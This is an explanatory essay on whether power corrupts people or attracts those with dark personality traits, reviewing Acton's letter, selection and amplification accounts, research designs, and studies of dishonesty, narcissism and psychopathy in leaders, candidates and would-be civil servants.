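# Does power corrupt, or do people with dark personalities seek it?

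## What do the two explanations claim, and what would tell them apart?

People in positions of power seem to lie, exploit and ignore others more than the people beneath them do. Philosophers have tried to explain this since antiquity, psychologists have studied it experimentally since the 1970s, and economists and political scientists now study it too. The two main explanations are that power makes people worse, and that people who were already callous or dishonest are more likely to end up with power. Both can be true, so the useful question is how much each contributes.

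The best-known statement on the subject is "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely," which the British historian Lord Acton wrote to Mandell Creighton on 5 April 1887 (*Acton-Creighton Correspondence*). According to *Power and corruption* in First Things, Acton had criticized Creighton's history of the papacy in a review for a journal that Creighton edited, and Creighton printed the review but objected in private. Acton's letter was his reply. Its next sentence, which people rarely quote, begins "Great men are almost always bad men". Acton thought this held even for men with influence but no authority, and that authority corrupted them further, so the letter behind the corruption theory's slogan also describes people who were bad to start with.

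Acton argued that historians should presume popes and kings guilty, and more strongly the greater their power. That presumption is equally sound under either explanation, since a historian can judge a dead pope without knowing whether the papacy made him cruel. But the explanation matters to anyone designing an institution. If bad people seek office, the remedy is better recruitment. If office corrupts decent people, better recruitment will help less than expected, and the institution needs audits, term limits and ways to remove people.

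The rival claim is older than Acton. Sturm and Antonakis (2015), in *Interpersonal Power*, trace it to Plato, who wanted to keep people who seek power for its own sake out of office. Its best-known recent advocate is the political scientist Brian Klaas, who interviewed more than 500 powerful people and argues in *Corruptible* that power both corrupts people and attracts the wrong ones. Some readers have turned this into a rejection of Acton. Christianity Today, for example, summarised the book as arguing that corruptible people seek power more than power corrupts them.

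### Power and the dark traits

Power is control over outcomes that other people care about, such as pay, punishment, jobs or freedom. Sturm and Antonakis tabulated more than twenty definitions of power before offering their own, "having the discretion and the means to asymmetrically enforce one's will over others". Their definition is broader because it includes a charismatic speaker who controls nobody's salary. Defining power as control over outcomes fits the research better, because a manager, a mayor and a participant in a payment experiment all have that control.

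Having power is also different from feeling powerful, and experimenters study both. In power priming, they make people feel powerful for a few minutes without giving them any power, for example by asking them to recall a time when they had it. With role-based power, they give a participant control over another person's pay, tasks or treatment.

People gain rank, which is related to power, through dominance (force and intimidation) or prestige (respect earned for skill). In *Cheating at the Top*, Kim and Guinote (2021) measured dominance by asking people how much they agreed with statements such as "Others know it is better to let me have my way."

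Dark traits are lasting dispositions to put oneself first at others' cost. The three that researchers study most make up the dark triad:

- Narcissism is a sense of superiority and entitlement with a need for admiration.
- Machiavellianism is a cynical, calculating readiness to manipulate others.
- Psychopathy is callousness and lack of remorse, often with impulsiveness. In this research it is a matter of degree in the general population and not a diagnosis.

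Paulhus and Williams (2002), in *The Dark Triad of personality*, gave 245 students questionnaires measuring narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The correlations between the traits ranged from .25 to .50, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The traits overlap, but someone can be high on one and average on another. Of the five broad dimensions that personality psychologists commonly use, only low agreeableness was correlated with all three traits.

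Researchers still disagree about what the traits have in common. *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'*, from the University of Copenhagen, describes a single underlying tendency to maximise one's own benefit regardless of the harm to others, together with beliefs that justify doing so. *Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality* reports that researchers increasingly add everyday sadism as a fourth trait, and that some argue the core is better described by low scores on honesty and humility, or on agreeableness. A finding about power and narcissism may therefore not hold for psychopathy.

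### Selection, corruption and amplification

The selection account claims that people with dark traits are more likely to seek, win and keep power. Kling, in *Can We Pick Better Leaders?*, quotes Klaas's wish for a world in which good people "seek power, get it, and hold onto it", and selection can operate at each of those stages. Klaas remarks that being president of a homeowners' association looks burdensome to anyone without a thirst for power, so the candidates may be unusual before anybody votes. Voters, boards and bosses then choose among the candidates, perhaps mistaking confidence for ability. Later, some of those chosen lose their positions and others keep them. Selection at one stage can offset selection at another. If people with dark traits apply twice as often as others but each of their applications is half as likely to succeed, they will be no more common among those appointed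 than in the general population.

The corruption account claims that holding power makes people worse than they would otherwise have been. The review *On power and its corrupting effects* states flatly that power "is a corrupting force". Corruption in this sense is broader than bribery, which is only one possible result. The proposed mechanisms include a growing sense of entitlement and a loss of interest in what other people think.

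The amplification account holds that power frees people to act on dispositions they already have. Psychologists call a situation "weak" when it puts few constraints on behaviour, and personality predicts conduct better in weak situations. Sturm and Antonakis argue that power can create such situations because it brings discretion. Consider a greedy clerk who has a supervisor and no budget. If he is promoted to run the department, he gains a budget and is supervised less, so the same greed starts to cost other people money. Likewise, a generous clerk would become a more visibly generous head of department. Amplification therefore predicts that power widens the differences in how people behave, but not necessarily that it makes them behave worse on average.

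Corruption and amplification are hard to tell apart partly because "worse" can refer to a passing state of mind, such as overconfidence or inattention, a lasting trait that would show up in other settings and years, or the way a person treats others. A new manager who shouts at his staff might be in a bad mood, or he might have become harsher over months in the job. He might also have been prone to shouting before he had any staff.

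Published definitions of corruption often fail to separate character from conduct. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, by Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, defines corruption as moral deterioration that leads to an abuse of power for personal gain, against social or moral norms. Their experiments measure conduct, specifically how much money leaders take at their followers' expense. If a leader takes more when he has more followers, that doesn't show that his character has changed, because amplification predicts the same behaviour from someone greedy. To separate the two accounts, researchers have to measure dispositions before people get power, then see whether decent people deteriorate too, or whether dispositions themselves have shifted some years later.

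Kim and Guinote raise another possibility, that powerful people's misdeeds are just easier to notice because they affect so many others. Anecdotes and news reports are especially prone to this bias. Giving the same test to people with and without power largely avoids it.

### Splitting the gap

Suppose researchers have given everyone the same test and found a real gap. Then the observed gap between holders and non-holders equals the effect of power on those who hold it plus the gap that would have existed without power. In symbols, let D be 1 for people who hold power and 0 for people who do not. Let Y¹ be a person's score if they hold power and Y⁰ the same person's score if they do not. E stands for an average, and the bar means "among". Then:

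$$E[Y \mid D=1] - E[Y \mid D=0] = E[Y^1 - Y^0 \mid D=1] + \big(E[Y^0 \mid D=1] - E[Y^0 \mid D=0]\big)$$

*Selection Problem*, a section of an online guide to data analysis, calls the bracketed part selection bias. Researchers usually try to remove this bias, but here it is one of the two quantities people want to know. Nobody can observe how callous power holders would be today if they had never gained power, so researchers have to estimate it from other people or from an earlier time.

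Suppose that people with power average 60 on a callousness scale from 0 to 100, and people without it average 50. Researchers also tested both groups some years earlier, before anyone in either group had power, and the future power holders averaged 57 while the others averaged 50. Since the others' average has not changed, it is reasonable to assume that the power holders would have stayed at 57 without power. Selection then accounts for 7 points of the 10-point gap (57 − 50) and power for the other 3 (60 − 57).

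The split goes wrong if the worst holders lose their jobs. Suppose 100 people take office with an average callousness score of 57, and power raises each score by 3 points. Their employer then dismisses the ten most callous, who now average 90, leaving ninety people who average 56.7. Anyone comparing today's holders with the original intake would conclude that power had made people slightly kinder. Following the same individuals corrects the error here, because the remaining ninety started at 53.7 and did rise by 3. But that method fails if the people who changed most are the ones dismissed. If the average rise of 3 points came entirely from ten people who each rose by 30, and those ten lost their jobs, the remaining ninety would show no change.

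A different error can arise if people change in anticipation of power. Perhaps the future holders originally scored 54 and became more callous while competing for promotion, reaching 57. Testing them just before promotion gives the split above, with 7 points due to selection and 3 to power. Testing them five years earlier gives 4 points to selection and 6 to power. Which split is right depends on whether the prospect of power counts as part of power's effect, and researchers can't settle that with statistics. Candidates may also hide their callousness until they have the job. If people whose true score is 57 answer so that they score 54, the researcher will attribute 6 points to power when it caused only 3.

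Klaas's word "corruptible" raises a subtler problem, because a corruptible person may not be bad yet. Suppose half the population would become 6 points more callous in power, the other half would not change, and both halves score 50 today. If only the susceptible half seek office, the holders end up at 56. The formula assigns all 6 points to power, which is arithmetically correct, but filling the same offices by lottery would have halved the average increase. Selection therefore had a large effect even though the people who sought office scored the same beforehand as those who didn't.

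Amplification has the same structure. Take the scores now as a record of callous conduct. Let a be the change that power causes in a person of average disposition, and b the extra change for each point by which someone stood above the average beforehand. If T is the holders' average head start, then:

$$\text{average effect of power on holders} = a + bT$$

If power corrupts everyone alike, b is zero, and if it only amplifies existing differences, a is zero. With a head start of 7 points, amplification alone, at about 0.43 per point, produces the same 3-point change as a uniform effect. Averages alone therefore cannot distinguish the two effects, and researchers need to know whose conduct changed.

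### What each research design can show

A cross-sectional comparison measures people with and without power at a single point in time. It can show a gap between them, the 10 points in the example, but not how much of it each explanation accounts for. Much of the research on leaders and dark traits is cross-sectional. Bueno-de la Fuente, Núñez-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) would have included studies that followed people over time in *Relationship Between Leadership, Personality, and the Dark Triad in Workplace*, but all fifteen studies that met their criteria, with 16,621 participants in total, were cross-sectional. Adjusting statistically for personality is of limited help, because power may have shaped the personality being adjusted for. Kim and Guinote recognized this problem in their own survey of employees, and in a later experiment they measured dominance a week before assigning anyone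 a powerful role.

When a laboratory experiment assigns power at random, the people who get it start out, on average, like everybody else, so any difference that emerges is an effect of the assignment. Bendahan and colleagues, for instance, used variants of the dictator game, in which one participant decides how to divide money between themselves and others who have no say. They varied how many followers each leader controlled and how much choice the leader had. Such experiments give clean evidence about conduct and states of mind but almost none about lasting traits, since the power is slight and soon over. Random assignment also gives power to people who would never have sought it, so if Klaas is right about who seeks power, the laboratory average could understate what power does to actual holders. And when experimenters prime participants with the idea of power instead of giving them any,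 participants may guess the purpose and behave as they think powerful people do.

A panel study measures the same people repeatedly over years, before and after some of them rise to power. Of these designs, only this one can directly show a personality changing, and it can also show whether the people who rose were already different. It needs a comparison group of similar people who did not rise, because people change with age anyway. The results are distorted if researchers lose track of people who were dismissed from power or take the first measurement too late. Something else may also have caused both the promotion and the change, such as a divorce that left someone harder and freer to work long hours.

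A close-election comparison, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, compares narrow winners with narrow losers. When a few dozen votes decide a contest, who wins is nearly a matter of chance, so the comparison comes close to randomly assigning real office with real stakes. Both candidates wanted the job, so it can't show who seeks power. The results apply to politicians who nearly lost, and those with safe seats may respond differently. The losers are also an imperfect baseline, because defeat may embitter them or they may take a powerful job elsewhere. Researchers also need an outcome they can observe for both groups, so they usually rely on public records of things like wealth or criminal convictions, which measure conduct.

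### Reading the numbers

Effect size (d) is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much individuals typically vary. If callousness scores in the invented example have a standard deviation of 10, the whole gap is a d of 1.0, of which selection contributes 0.7 and power 0.3. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. At 0.3 the groups overlap heavily. If you pick one person at random from each, the one from the higher-scoring group will have the higher score about 58 times in 100. The labels are only conventions, and *Mastering Metrics* describes health gaps of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations between insured and uninsured Americans as large. Many studies report a correlation instead. With two groups of equal size, a correlation of .10 corresponds to a d of about 0.2.

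A confidence interval shows how precisely a study has estimated a number. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Kim and Guinote found that 65 employees who had power at work averaged 3.50 for dominance on a seven-point scale, while 114 who did not averaged 3.18, a d of 0.31. Their figures imply a 95% interval for d from barely above zero to about 0.6, so the true difference could be negligible or fairly substantial. If an interval includes zero, the study has not established an effect. The interval must also be narrow to show that any effect is small.

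Replication means running a study again with new participants, ideally many more of them, and in a direct replication with the same procedure. It matters because journals have tended to publish striking results and not null ones. A small study gets a striking result only when its estimate is large, which often happens by chance, so published effects from small studies tend to shrink when the studies are repeated. One failed replication does not prove the original wrong, since the new participants or setting may differ in some way that matters. It is much harder to explain several large replications that all find an effect near zero by such differences.

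## Are people with dark traits more likely to seek power?

Narcissistic people are more likely than others to say that they want to lead. Machiavellian people are slightly keener to lead than average, and psychopathic people apparently aren't keener at all. It is harder to establish how much of the misconduct of powerful people this explains. Kim and Guinote's *Cheating at the Top* addresses that question in five studies with 1,366 participants in total, but it measures dominance instead of the dark traits. It concludes that dominant people cheat more and are more likely to end up with power, and that this may be why power and dishonesty go together.

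### Dominance, power and cheating

In the first study, 204 students threw a die twice in private and reported the total, receiving one raffle ticket for each point they reported. Dominance can't affect how a die lands, so apart from chance, any correlation between dominance and the reported totals must come from lying. Kim and Guinote found a correlation of .255. Students one standard deviation above average in dominance reported about half a point more than average students, on a total that should average seven. Random variation in the throws makes the totals a noisy measure of lying, so the correlation between dominance and actual lying is probably higher. Prestige did not clearly predict the totals.

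In their second study, Kim and Guinote could identify individual liars. They asked 179 employees to roll five virtual dice, and told them that a total of 14 or more would qualify them for a well-paid further study. The dice always added up to 12, so the 63 people who claimed at least 14 were lying. The researchers classed employees as powerful if they supervised others and held a middle or upper position in their organisation. These employees were somewhat more dominant than the rest (d = 0.31), and more of them lied. The published figures imply that 30 of the 65 powerful employees lied (46%), against 33 of the 114 others (29%).

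Kim and Guinote found a similar pattern in the summer of 2020, when they asked 664 members of local Facebook groups how much they had broken Covid-19 lockdown rules. Among the 500 who had jobs, supervisors were more dominant than other employees (d = 0.39) and admitted to slightly more rule-breaking (d = 0.19). The rule-breaking was self-reported, and dominant people may simply be less embarrassed to admit it.

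The remaining two studies were experiments that assigned power at random. In one, pairs of students ran an imaginary art gallery, one as manager and the other as assistant. The manager chose the assistant's task and gave an evaluation that determined how large a voucher the assistant could win. Everyone then had a chance to cheat on some puzzles. Students in a trial run had hardly lied, so Kim and Guinote instead measured how readily participants excused dishonesty. Managers excused it slightly less than assistants did.

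The second experiment used power priming. One group of British working adults wrote about a time when they had power over someone, and another group wrote about a time when someone had power over them. All 178 then reported how many of six puzzles they had solved, for a bonus of up to 50 pence. Only three of the puzzles could be solved. Writing about having power made no clear difference to how many puzzles people claimed to have solved.

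Dominance went with dishonesty in all five studies, while the results for power were mixed:

| Study | Participants | Measure of dishonesty | Correlation with dominance | Correlation with power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raffle | 204 students | Reported die throws | .26 | Not measured |
| Employees | 179 employees | Claiming an impossible total | .22 | .17 |
| Art gallery | 141 students | Excusing dishonesty | .22 | −.15 |
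| Puzzles | 178 working adults | Claiming unsolvable puzzles | .18 | .08 |
| Lockdown | 664 adults (500 for power) | Admitted rule-breaking | .14 | .09 |

People with powerful jobs were more dishonest, but people the researchers gave power to at random were not. The selection account predicts this result, but we would also see it if power took years to corrupt people.

### How much of the link does dominance explain?

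Kim and Guinote's main evidence for self-selection comes from the two surveys of people with real jobs. They used regression, which estimates how well each factor predicts dishonesty when the others are held constant. Power initially predicted dishonesty in both surveys, but it was no longer a statistically significant predictor once they controlled for dominance and prestige, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for its effect included zero.

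However, the estimates themselves barely moved. Among the 179 employees, the coefficient for power fell from 0.360 to 0.299, a drop of 17%. The published statistics imply a confidence interval of about 0.04 to 0.68 before the adjustment and −0.04 to 0.64 after it. Those are almost the same result. The first interval only just excluded zero, so a small shift was enough to include it. (Coefficients in this type of regression can also change size for technical reasons when a researcher adds another factor, so the 17% is approximate.)

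The result is nearly the same in the lockdown survey, which doesn't have that complication. Controlling for dominance lowered the coefficient for power by 15%, from 0.121 to 0.103. It could hardly have fallen further, because supervisors scored only 0.34 points higher on dominance, and each extra point went with about 0.065 more rule-breaking. Multiplied together, these account for about 0.02 of the 0.12 gap in rule-breaking.

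The same reasoning would imply that dominance had nothing to do with cheating, which would be an odd conclusion. In the puzzle experiment, the coefficient for dominance fell from 0.162 to 0.139 and stopped being significant when Kim and Guinote controlled for how much people enjoyed the writing task and how motivated they were to do well.

Dominance seems to account for roughly a sixth of the link between power and dishonesty in these surveys. The rest could be an effect of power or of some other trait common among powerful people, and because the intervals are wide, some of it could be chance. The paper's title claims only that dominance explains dishonesty more consistently than power does, and the five studies support that. They don't show that power and dishonesty go together mainly because dominant people are more likely to hold power.

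Even a sixth may be too much to attribute to selection. If power made people more dominant, controlling for dominance hides part of power's effect. Someone who has managed a department for ten years may agree that others know it is better to let her have her way because that is true in her department. Questionnaires also measure dominance imperfectly, so controlling for the scores removes only part of the trait's influence. This error is smaller and works in the other direction, and correcting for it would raise the sixth to perhaps a fifth.

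Kim and Guinote avoided this problem in both experiments by measuring dominance about a week before they assigned power. The assigned power could not have affected the dominance scores, so the link between dominance and dishonesty in the experiments cannot be a by-product of it. But the working adults in the puzzle experiment may already have become more dominant through their jobs. And in the two surveys of real jobs, which are the paper's only evidence that dominant people hold more power, the researchers measured dominance and power at the same time.

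Some independent evidence suggests that dominance comes first. *Whither dominance?* (Altschul, 2024) reviews research on humans and other primates, and describes dominance as a stable trait, unlike rank, which changes with circumstances. Studies of human twins and of ape family trees suggest that dominance is at least moderately heritable. It is therefore unlikely to be purely a product of people's jobs, though their jobs may well have some effect. Only a panel study that began before people started their careers could settle the matter.

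The lockdown survey also offers weak evidence that power strengthens the effect of dominance on rule-breaking. More dominant supervisors broke more rules (a coefficient of 0.122), but dominance made no difference among employees without power. The difference in this effect between the two groups narrowly missed statistical significance, and when Kim and Guinote pooled four of their studies, they found no sign that power strengthened the effect of dominance.

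### Do dominant people want power?

Kim and Guinote also asked participants in the art-gallery experiment how much they enjoyed their role and how well it suited them. The more dominant assistants rated their role lower than the less dominant ones did, averaging 4.76 against 5.85 on a seven-point scale. In the regression, dominant managers appeared to like managing more than other managers did, but the paper's averages for more and less dominant managers are nearly identical, at 5.39 and 5.40. The firmer finding is therefore that dominant people are less happy working under someone else. This is a slightly different motive from wanting to be in charge, and it could lead someone to start a one-person business as easily as to seek promotion.

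In the puzzle experiment, dominant people tended to enjoy writing about a time when they had power, but the result fell just short of statistical significance. Nobody in either experiment chose a role, whereas people who answer an advertisement for a prison study do choose to take part. The experiments show what dominant people like once they are in a position, which is only indirect evidence of what they would seek.

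A dominant person is also not necessarily a dark one. Altschul reports a correlation of about .5 between dominance and narcissism, which is high for two personality traits but means that they share only a quarter of their variation. Machiavellianism is linked mainly to the forceful, controlling side of dominance that Kim and Guinote measured, and has no notable relation to wanting to lead a group. A well-known psychopathy questionnaire includes items that measure "fearless dominance", meaning boldness and low anxiety, but those items may have nothing to do with clinical psychopathy. Dominant people also tend to have high self-esteem and to believe that they control their own lives, and neither of those is a fault. Kim and Guinote's results therefore can't substitute for evidence about narcissists or psychopaths.

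### Which dark traits go with wanting to lead?

In *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad*, Kennedy, Chan and colleagues (2021) measured all three dark traits in 750 university students in Singapore and asked how far the students agreed with statements such as "I plan to become a general leader or manager in the near future". Agreement correlated .27 with narcissism, .17 with Machiavellianism and −.02 with psychopathy.

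These correlations are modest, but they matter more when few people apply. Suppose only the 10% of students who are keenest to lead ever try for a senior post, and scores follow a bell curve. The applicants would be about 0.47 standard deviations above average in narcissism, 0.30 above in Machiavellianism, and roughly average in psychopathy. Even a selection committee that picked among them at random would appoint leaders who were, as a group, noticeably more narcissistic than the average student.

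Kennedy and colleagues then controlled for the Big Five personality traits. Narcissism still predicted an intention to lead, with a coefficient of .20. The coefficient for Machiavellianism fell from .13 to .04, so most of the Machiavellian students' interest in leading seems to come from broader traits such as extraversion. The coefficient for psychopathy was slightly negative. Extraversion predicted the intention to lead better than any dark trait did, with a coefficient of .33.

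The students' reasons for leading differed more than their plans. Psychologists distinguish three motives. Some people enjoy leading and think of themselves as leaders, some feel a duty to lead when asked, and some are willing to lead even if it requires personal sacrifice and brings no privileges. Students high in narcissism or Machiavellianism were more likely to say that they enjoyed leading. But students high in any of the three dark traits were less willing to make sacrifices to lead, with correlations of −.31 for narcissism, −.26 for Machiavellianism and −.22 for psychopathy. A meta-analysis by Badura and colleagues, which Kennedy and colleagues quote, found the same contrast for narcissism, which correlated .51 with enjoying leadership and −.17 with willingness to make sacrifices for it.

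Willingness to lead when it requires personal sacrifice was almost unrelated to planning to lead (.06). People who would make sacrifices as leaders are about as likely as anyone else to put themselves forward, while narcissists are more likely to. This is a problem for organisations that wait for volunteers, so Kennedy and colleagues recommend actively recruiting self-sacrificing people.

The finding of no link for psychopathy is less secure than the other two. The researchers asked only four questions per trait, and answers to the four about psychopathy were rather inconsistent with each other, which tends to hide real correlations. The students were also about 23 and describing plans. Some may want a title more than control over other people, and a person who craves control but finds management boring would have scored low.

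### How dark are people who run for office?

Election candidates have done more than say they intend to seek power. Maier, Dian and Oschatz (2022), in *Who Are the “Dark” Politicians?*, invited all 3,842 candidates in six German state elections in 2021 and 2022 to complete a survey. Of these, 43.5% took part, leaving 1,632 usable responses after the researchers removed people who had rushed through. The survey included a scale of six statements chosen to avoid putting politicians off, among them "I want my rivals to fail" and "People who mess with me always regret it". The scale combines narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and spite into a single score, so it can't show which of them is most common among candidates.

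On a scale from 1 to 5, the candidates averaged 2.50, with a standard deviation of 0.70. Maier and colleagues call this moderate and say it is 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than the average in a study of German students. If that gap were real, it would correspond to a d of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, much larger than any other difference in this section.

There are good reasons to doubt this comparison with students. The students answered different and longer questionnaires, which can produce different averages even in the same people. Some of the statements also mean something different to a politician. Candidates have actual rivals, and wanting them to fail is a normal part of running for office. A candidate who agrees that one should hide certain things to preserve one's reputation may be reacting to press scrutiny. To measure how unusual candidates are, researchers would need to give the same six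 statements to a sample of the general public, as Maier and colleagues recommend.

A more obvious weakness of self-reports is that ruthless people may lie about being ruthless or ignore the survey. Maier and colleagues argue that this can't be a severe problem, because the candidates rated themselves darker than the students did. But that argument relies on the same doubtful comparison. They also acknowledge that the true level may be higher than they found, since right-wing candidates reported darker personalities and two parties on the right had lower response rates. Also, 38% of participants stood for small parties with no seats in parliament. Many of them can hardly have expected to gain power, and may have run to make a point.

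Comparisons among the candidates are more trustworthy, because everyone answered the same questions. Candidates who were younger, further to the right, or more extreme in either direction scored higher on dark traits. Winners scored no higher than losers, which suggests that if politics does attract dark personalities, it does so before the election.

### Would-be civil servants in India and Denmark

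Questionnaires depend on dishonest people admitting what they are like. Two teams of economists avoided this problem by giving students a chance to cheat for money and then asking what jobs they wanted. Civil servants who issue permits or award contracts have the kind of power at issue here, though students may want such jobs for other reasons.

Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, asked 669 final-year students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and write down the results. The students earned half a rupee for each spot they reported. Honest totals average 147, and only one honest person in a hundred would exceed 173. About 34% of the students reported 173 or more. Students who cheated were 6.3 percent more likely to want a government job. When students divided money between themselves and a charity, those who kept more also tended to prefer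 government work.

Hanna and Wang gave the same task to 165 government nurses to test whether cheating at dice is related to misconduct in office. Inspectors had spent two years making surprise visits to the nurses' health centres to record who was missing. Nurses who reported above-average dice totals were 7.1 percent more likely to be fraudulently absent, collecting pay for days they didn't work. This is good evidence that cheating at dice is related to misconduct at work, but it is little evidence about whether dishonest people seek government jobs, because the nurses had been in government for eight and a half years on average and some may have become dishonest there.

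Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2015), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, ran a similar experiment in Denmark, which regularly ranks among the world's least corrupt countries. Their participants studied law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen, the subjects that most of the Danish state's administrators studied. The students won money for guessing die rolls correctly, but they reported each guess after seeing the roll, so they could cheat. The researchers estimated that about 14 to 17% of the students barely cheated and 17 to 23% cheated practically every time. Students who listed public administration among their top two career choices cheated 10 percentage points less than the others, a d of about 0.26.

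Hanna and Wang set out a simple model of the choice between government and business, and it helps to explain the contrast. In their model, a person prefers a government job if

$$k + g(P, C) > f(A)$$

Here k is the government salary, f(A) is what a person of ability A could earn in business, and g(P, C) is everything else the person gets out of a government job. g rises with P, how much they value serving the public, and with C, how willing they are to cheat. Where officials can easily take bribes or skip work, C adds a lot to g. A dishonest student in Bangalore can then expect more from a government post than an honest student with the same grades, so they are more likely to want one.

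Officials in Denmark have far fewer such opportunities. Danish courts have convicted more than ten public employees of accepting gifts from a single IT company, but bribery is too rare for a student to plan a career around it. Because C adds little, the choice depends on salary and the satisfaction of public service. Danish public jobs pay less than comparable private ones, and Barfort and colleagues found that dishonest students cared more about pay and gave less to others. Those students therefore preferred the private sector. Differences in generosity and concern about pay accounted for about 30% of the link between honesty and wanting a public job, and the rest remains unexplained.

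Raising officials' pay could have opposite effects in Denmark and India. When Barfort and colleagues asked Danish students to choose between public and private jobs at hypothetical salaries, higher public pay attracted more of the dishonest ones. But in Hanna and Wang's model, low official pay in a corrupt system deters honest people, because they won't make up the difference with bribes. Raising pay should bring some of them back. No one has tested that prediction in India, and the Danish result comes from hypothetical choices. Still, it would be a mistake to copy either country's pay policy without first considering what else the job offers a dishonest person.

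The job's reputation probably matters too, since students choose based on what they expect the job to be like. The more generous students preferred public service in Denmark but avoided it in India, which would make sense if people see it as a way to help others in Denmark and a way to get rich in India. Olsen argues in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, a conference abstract about the Danish research, that such differences sustain themselves, because an honest civil service attracts honest applicants, who keep it honest, while a corrupt one attracts people who hope to profit from it.

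That is plausible, but two countries are not enough to separate the explanations. India and Denmark differ in bribery, public pay and the reputation of officials, and the students differed too. Most of the Bangalore students were studying commerce at mid-ranking universities, while many of the Copenhagen students could expect to advise ministers. Still, the two experiments count against the idea that public power attracts dishonest people everywhere. Its appeal to them seems to depend on what they think they can get out of it.

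## Are people with dark traits more likely to be given power and to keep it?

Narcissists are slightly more likely to become leaders, mostly because they are outgoing. The evidence on selfish, combative people is mixed. They rise no further than anyone else in business, but among Belgian legislators they have had somewhat more successful careers. These differences are small, but they could still matter at the top of a large organisation, because people usually get there by winning several contests in a row.

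### Narcissists and first impressions

*Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies to get a more precise estimate. It examines separately whether narcissists become leaders and whether they are good at leading.

Across 18 samples with 3,131 people, narcissism correlated .12 with becoming a leader, or .16 after a correction for measurement error. In most of the samples, students did exercises such as a discussion in a group with no appointed leader, and other people then judged who had led. A discussion is too short to make someone a narcissist, so this correlation can't be an effect of power. But the people who emerged as leaders in these groups didn't control anyone's pay or job. Among working adults, the corrected correlation was a little lower, at .12.

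Narcissists did best with people who barely knew them. The corrected correlation was .18 when the raters had known them for less than a week and .09 when they had known them longer, though both estimates are imprecise enough that the true values could be equal. Grijalva and colleagues cite a study by Paulhus in which groups met for several weeks. Members described the narcissists as confident and entertaining after the first meeting, but as arrogant and cold by the end. If the same happens in workplaces, an employer who hires managers from outside after a few interviews will appoint more narcissists than one who promotes people the staff have known for years.

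Extraversion explains the whole advantage. It correlates .55 with narcissism and .33 with becoming a leader. Writing N, E and L for narcissism, extraversion and becoming a leader, the link between narcissism and leadership among equally extraverted people is:

$$\beta = \frac{r_{NL} - r_{NE}\,r_{EL}}{1 - r_{NE}^2} = \frac{.16 - .55 \times .33}{1 - .55^2} \approx -.03$$

A narcissist is therefore no more likely to become a leader than an equally outgoing person who isn't narcissistic, which suggests that groups aren't rewarding the entitlement itself. The .16 correlation is still real, because groups that pick outgoing people will end up with more narcissists.

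Once in charge, narcissists are about as effective as other leaders. Across 32 samples with 5,593 people, the corrected correlation between narcissism and effectiveness was .03. Narcissism correlated .29 with leaders' ratings of their own leadership, but only .04 with their supervisors' ratings and .02 with their peers'. A company that judges leaders by performance therefore has little reason to remove narcissists or to prefer them for the next promotion. Effective leaders aren't necessarily honest, since a manager can hit every target while cheating customers.

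Extreme narcissists may be an exception. In six samples totaling 1,713 working adults, supervisors rated moderately narcissistic leaders as more effective than those at either extreme, but the pattern accounted for well under 1% of the differences in ratings. Grijalva and colleagues also mention research by the Center for Creative Leadership, which found that managers' careers derailed for reasons including arrogance, insensitivity and betraying people's trust. These overlap with narcissism, although the Center did not explicitly connect them to it.

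### Psychopathy in leaders

In a meta-analysis of 92 studies, Landay, Harms and Credé found a weak positive correlation between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. Credé said that nothing suggested "every executive suite is staffed by psychopaths" (Iowa State University, 2018). In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms add that leaders with psychopathic tendencies were slightly less effective and that their employees strongly disliked them.

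According to the abstract reprinted by Medical Brief, men with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and were slightly more effective in the role. Among women, psychopathy had almost no link with becoming a leader and was associated with lower effectiveness. Landay and Harms see this as a double standard in which people tolerate ruthlessness in men but penalise it in women. Men and women may also have led in different kinds of jobs, which would make the results hard to compare.

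In a survey by Kennedy and colleagues, psychopathic students in Singapore were no keener to lead than their classmates. If psychopathy does help people gain power, it is probably because of how others respond to them, not because they are more ambitious. But in studies of people who were already in charge, the job may have made them more callous, which would produce the same correlation between psychopathy and power.

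### Do selfish people rise further at work?

In *People with disagreeable personalities* (2020), Anderson, Sharps and colleagues measured people's disagreeableness before their careers began, so holding power couldn't have shaped the answers. Disagreeableness is a tendency to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish. It is the low end of agreeableness, the only broad personality dimension that correlates with all three dark traits.

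Between 1999 and 2008, undergraduates and business students at three American universities took personality tests. In 2018, an average of 14 years later, 457 of them reported their rank at work, their control over subordinates and how much power they had. Disagreeableness barely predicted any of these (coefficient .045, 95% confidence interval −.04 to .14). Extraversion predicted power much better (.25). A second study of 214 people gave almost the same results, with coefficients of .020 for disagreeableness (−.12 to .15) and .24 for extraversion.

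Anderson and colleagues checked whether this average hid an advantage for some people. They found no sign that moderately disagreeable people did best, or that being disagreeable helped men but not women. It didn't clearly help in organisations with a combative culture either.

They also measured personality again in 2018, and disagreeableness was still unrelated to power. This counts against the corruption account, because if years of holding rank made people more selfish and combative, the powerful participants should by then have described themselves as more disagreeable than the others. However, someone who has become more selfish may not notice or admit it. Only about a third of the former students took part, and probably few of them were running large companies, so the result may not hold for people with the most power.

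Why doesn't intimidating people pay off? Anderson and colleagues found that it does, but that disagreeable people lose as much through their poor relationships. Disagreeable people behaved more aggressively at work, which went with having more power. They were also less generous and helpful, which went with having less. In symbols:

$$\text{net effect} = a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2$$

Here a₁ is how much more a disagreeable person intimidates others, and b₁ is how much power intimidation brings. a₂ is how much more generously a disagreeable person behaves, which is negative because they are less generous, and b₂ is how much power generosity brings. With invented values of 0.4 for a₁, −0.4 for a₂ and 0.2 for both b's, the person gains 0.08 in power through intimidation and loses 0.08 through lower generosity, so the two effects cancel.

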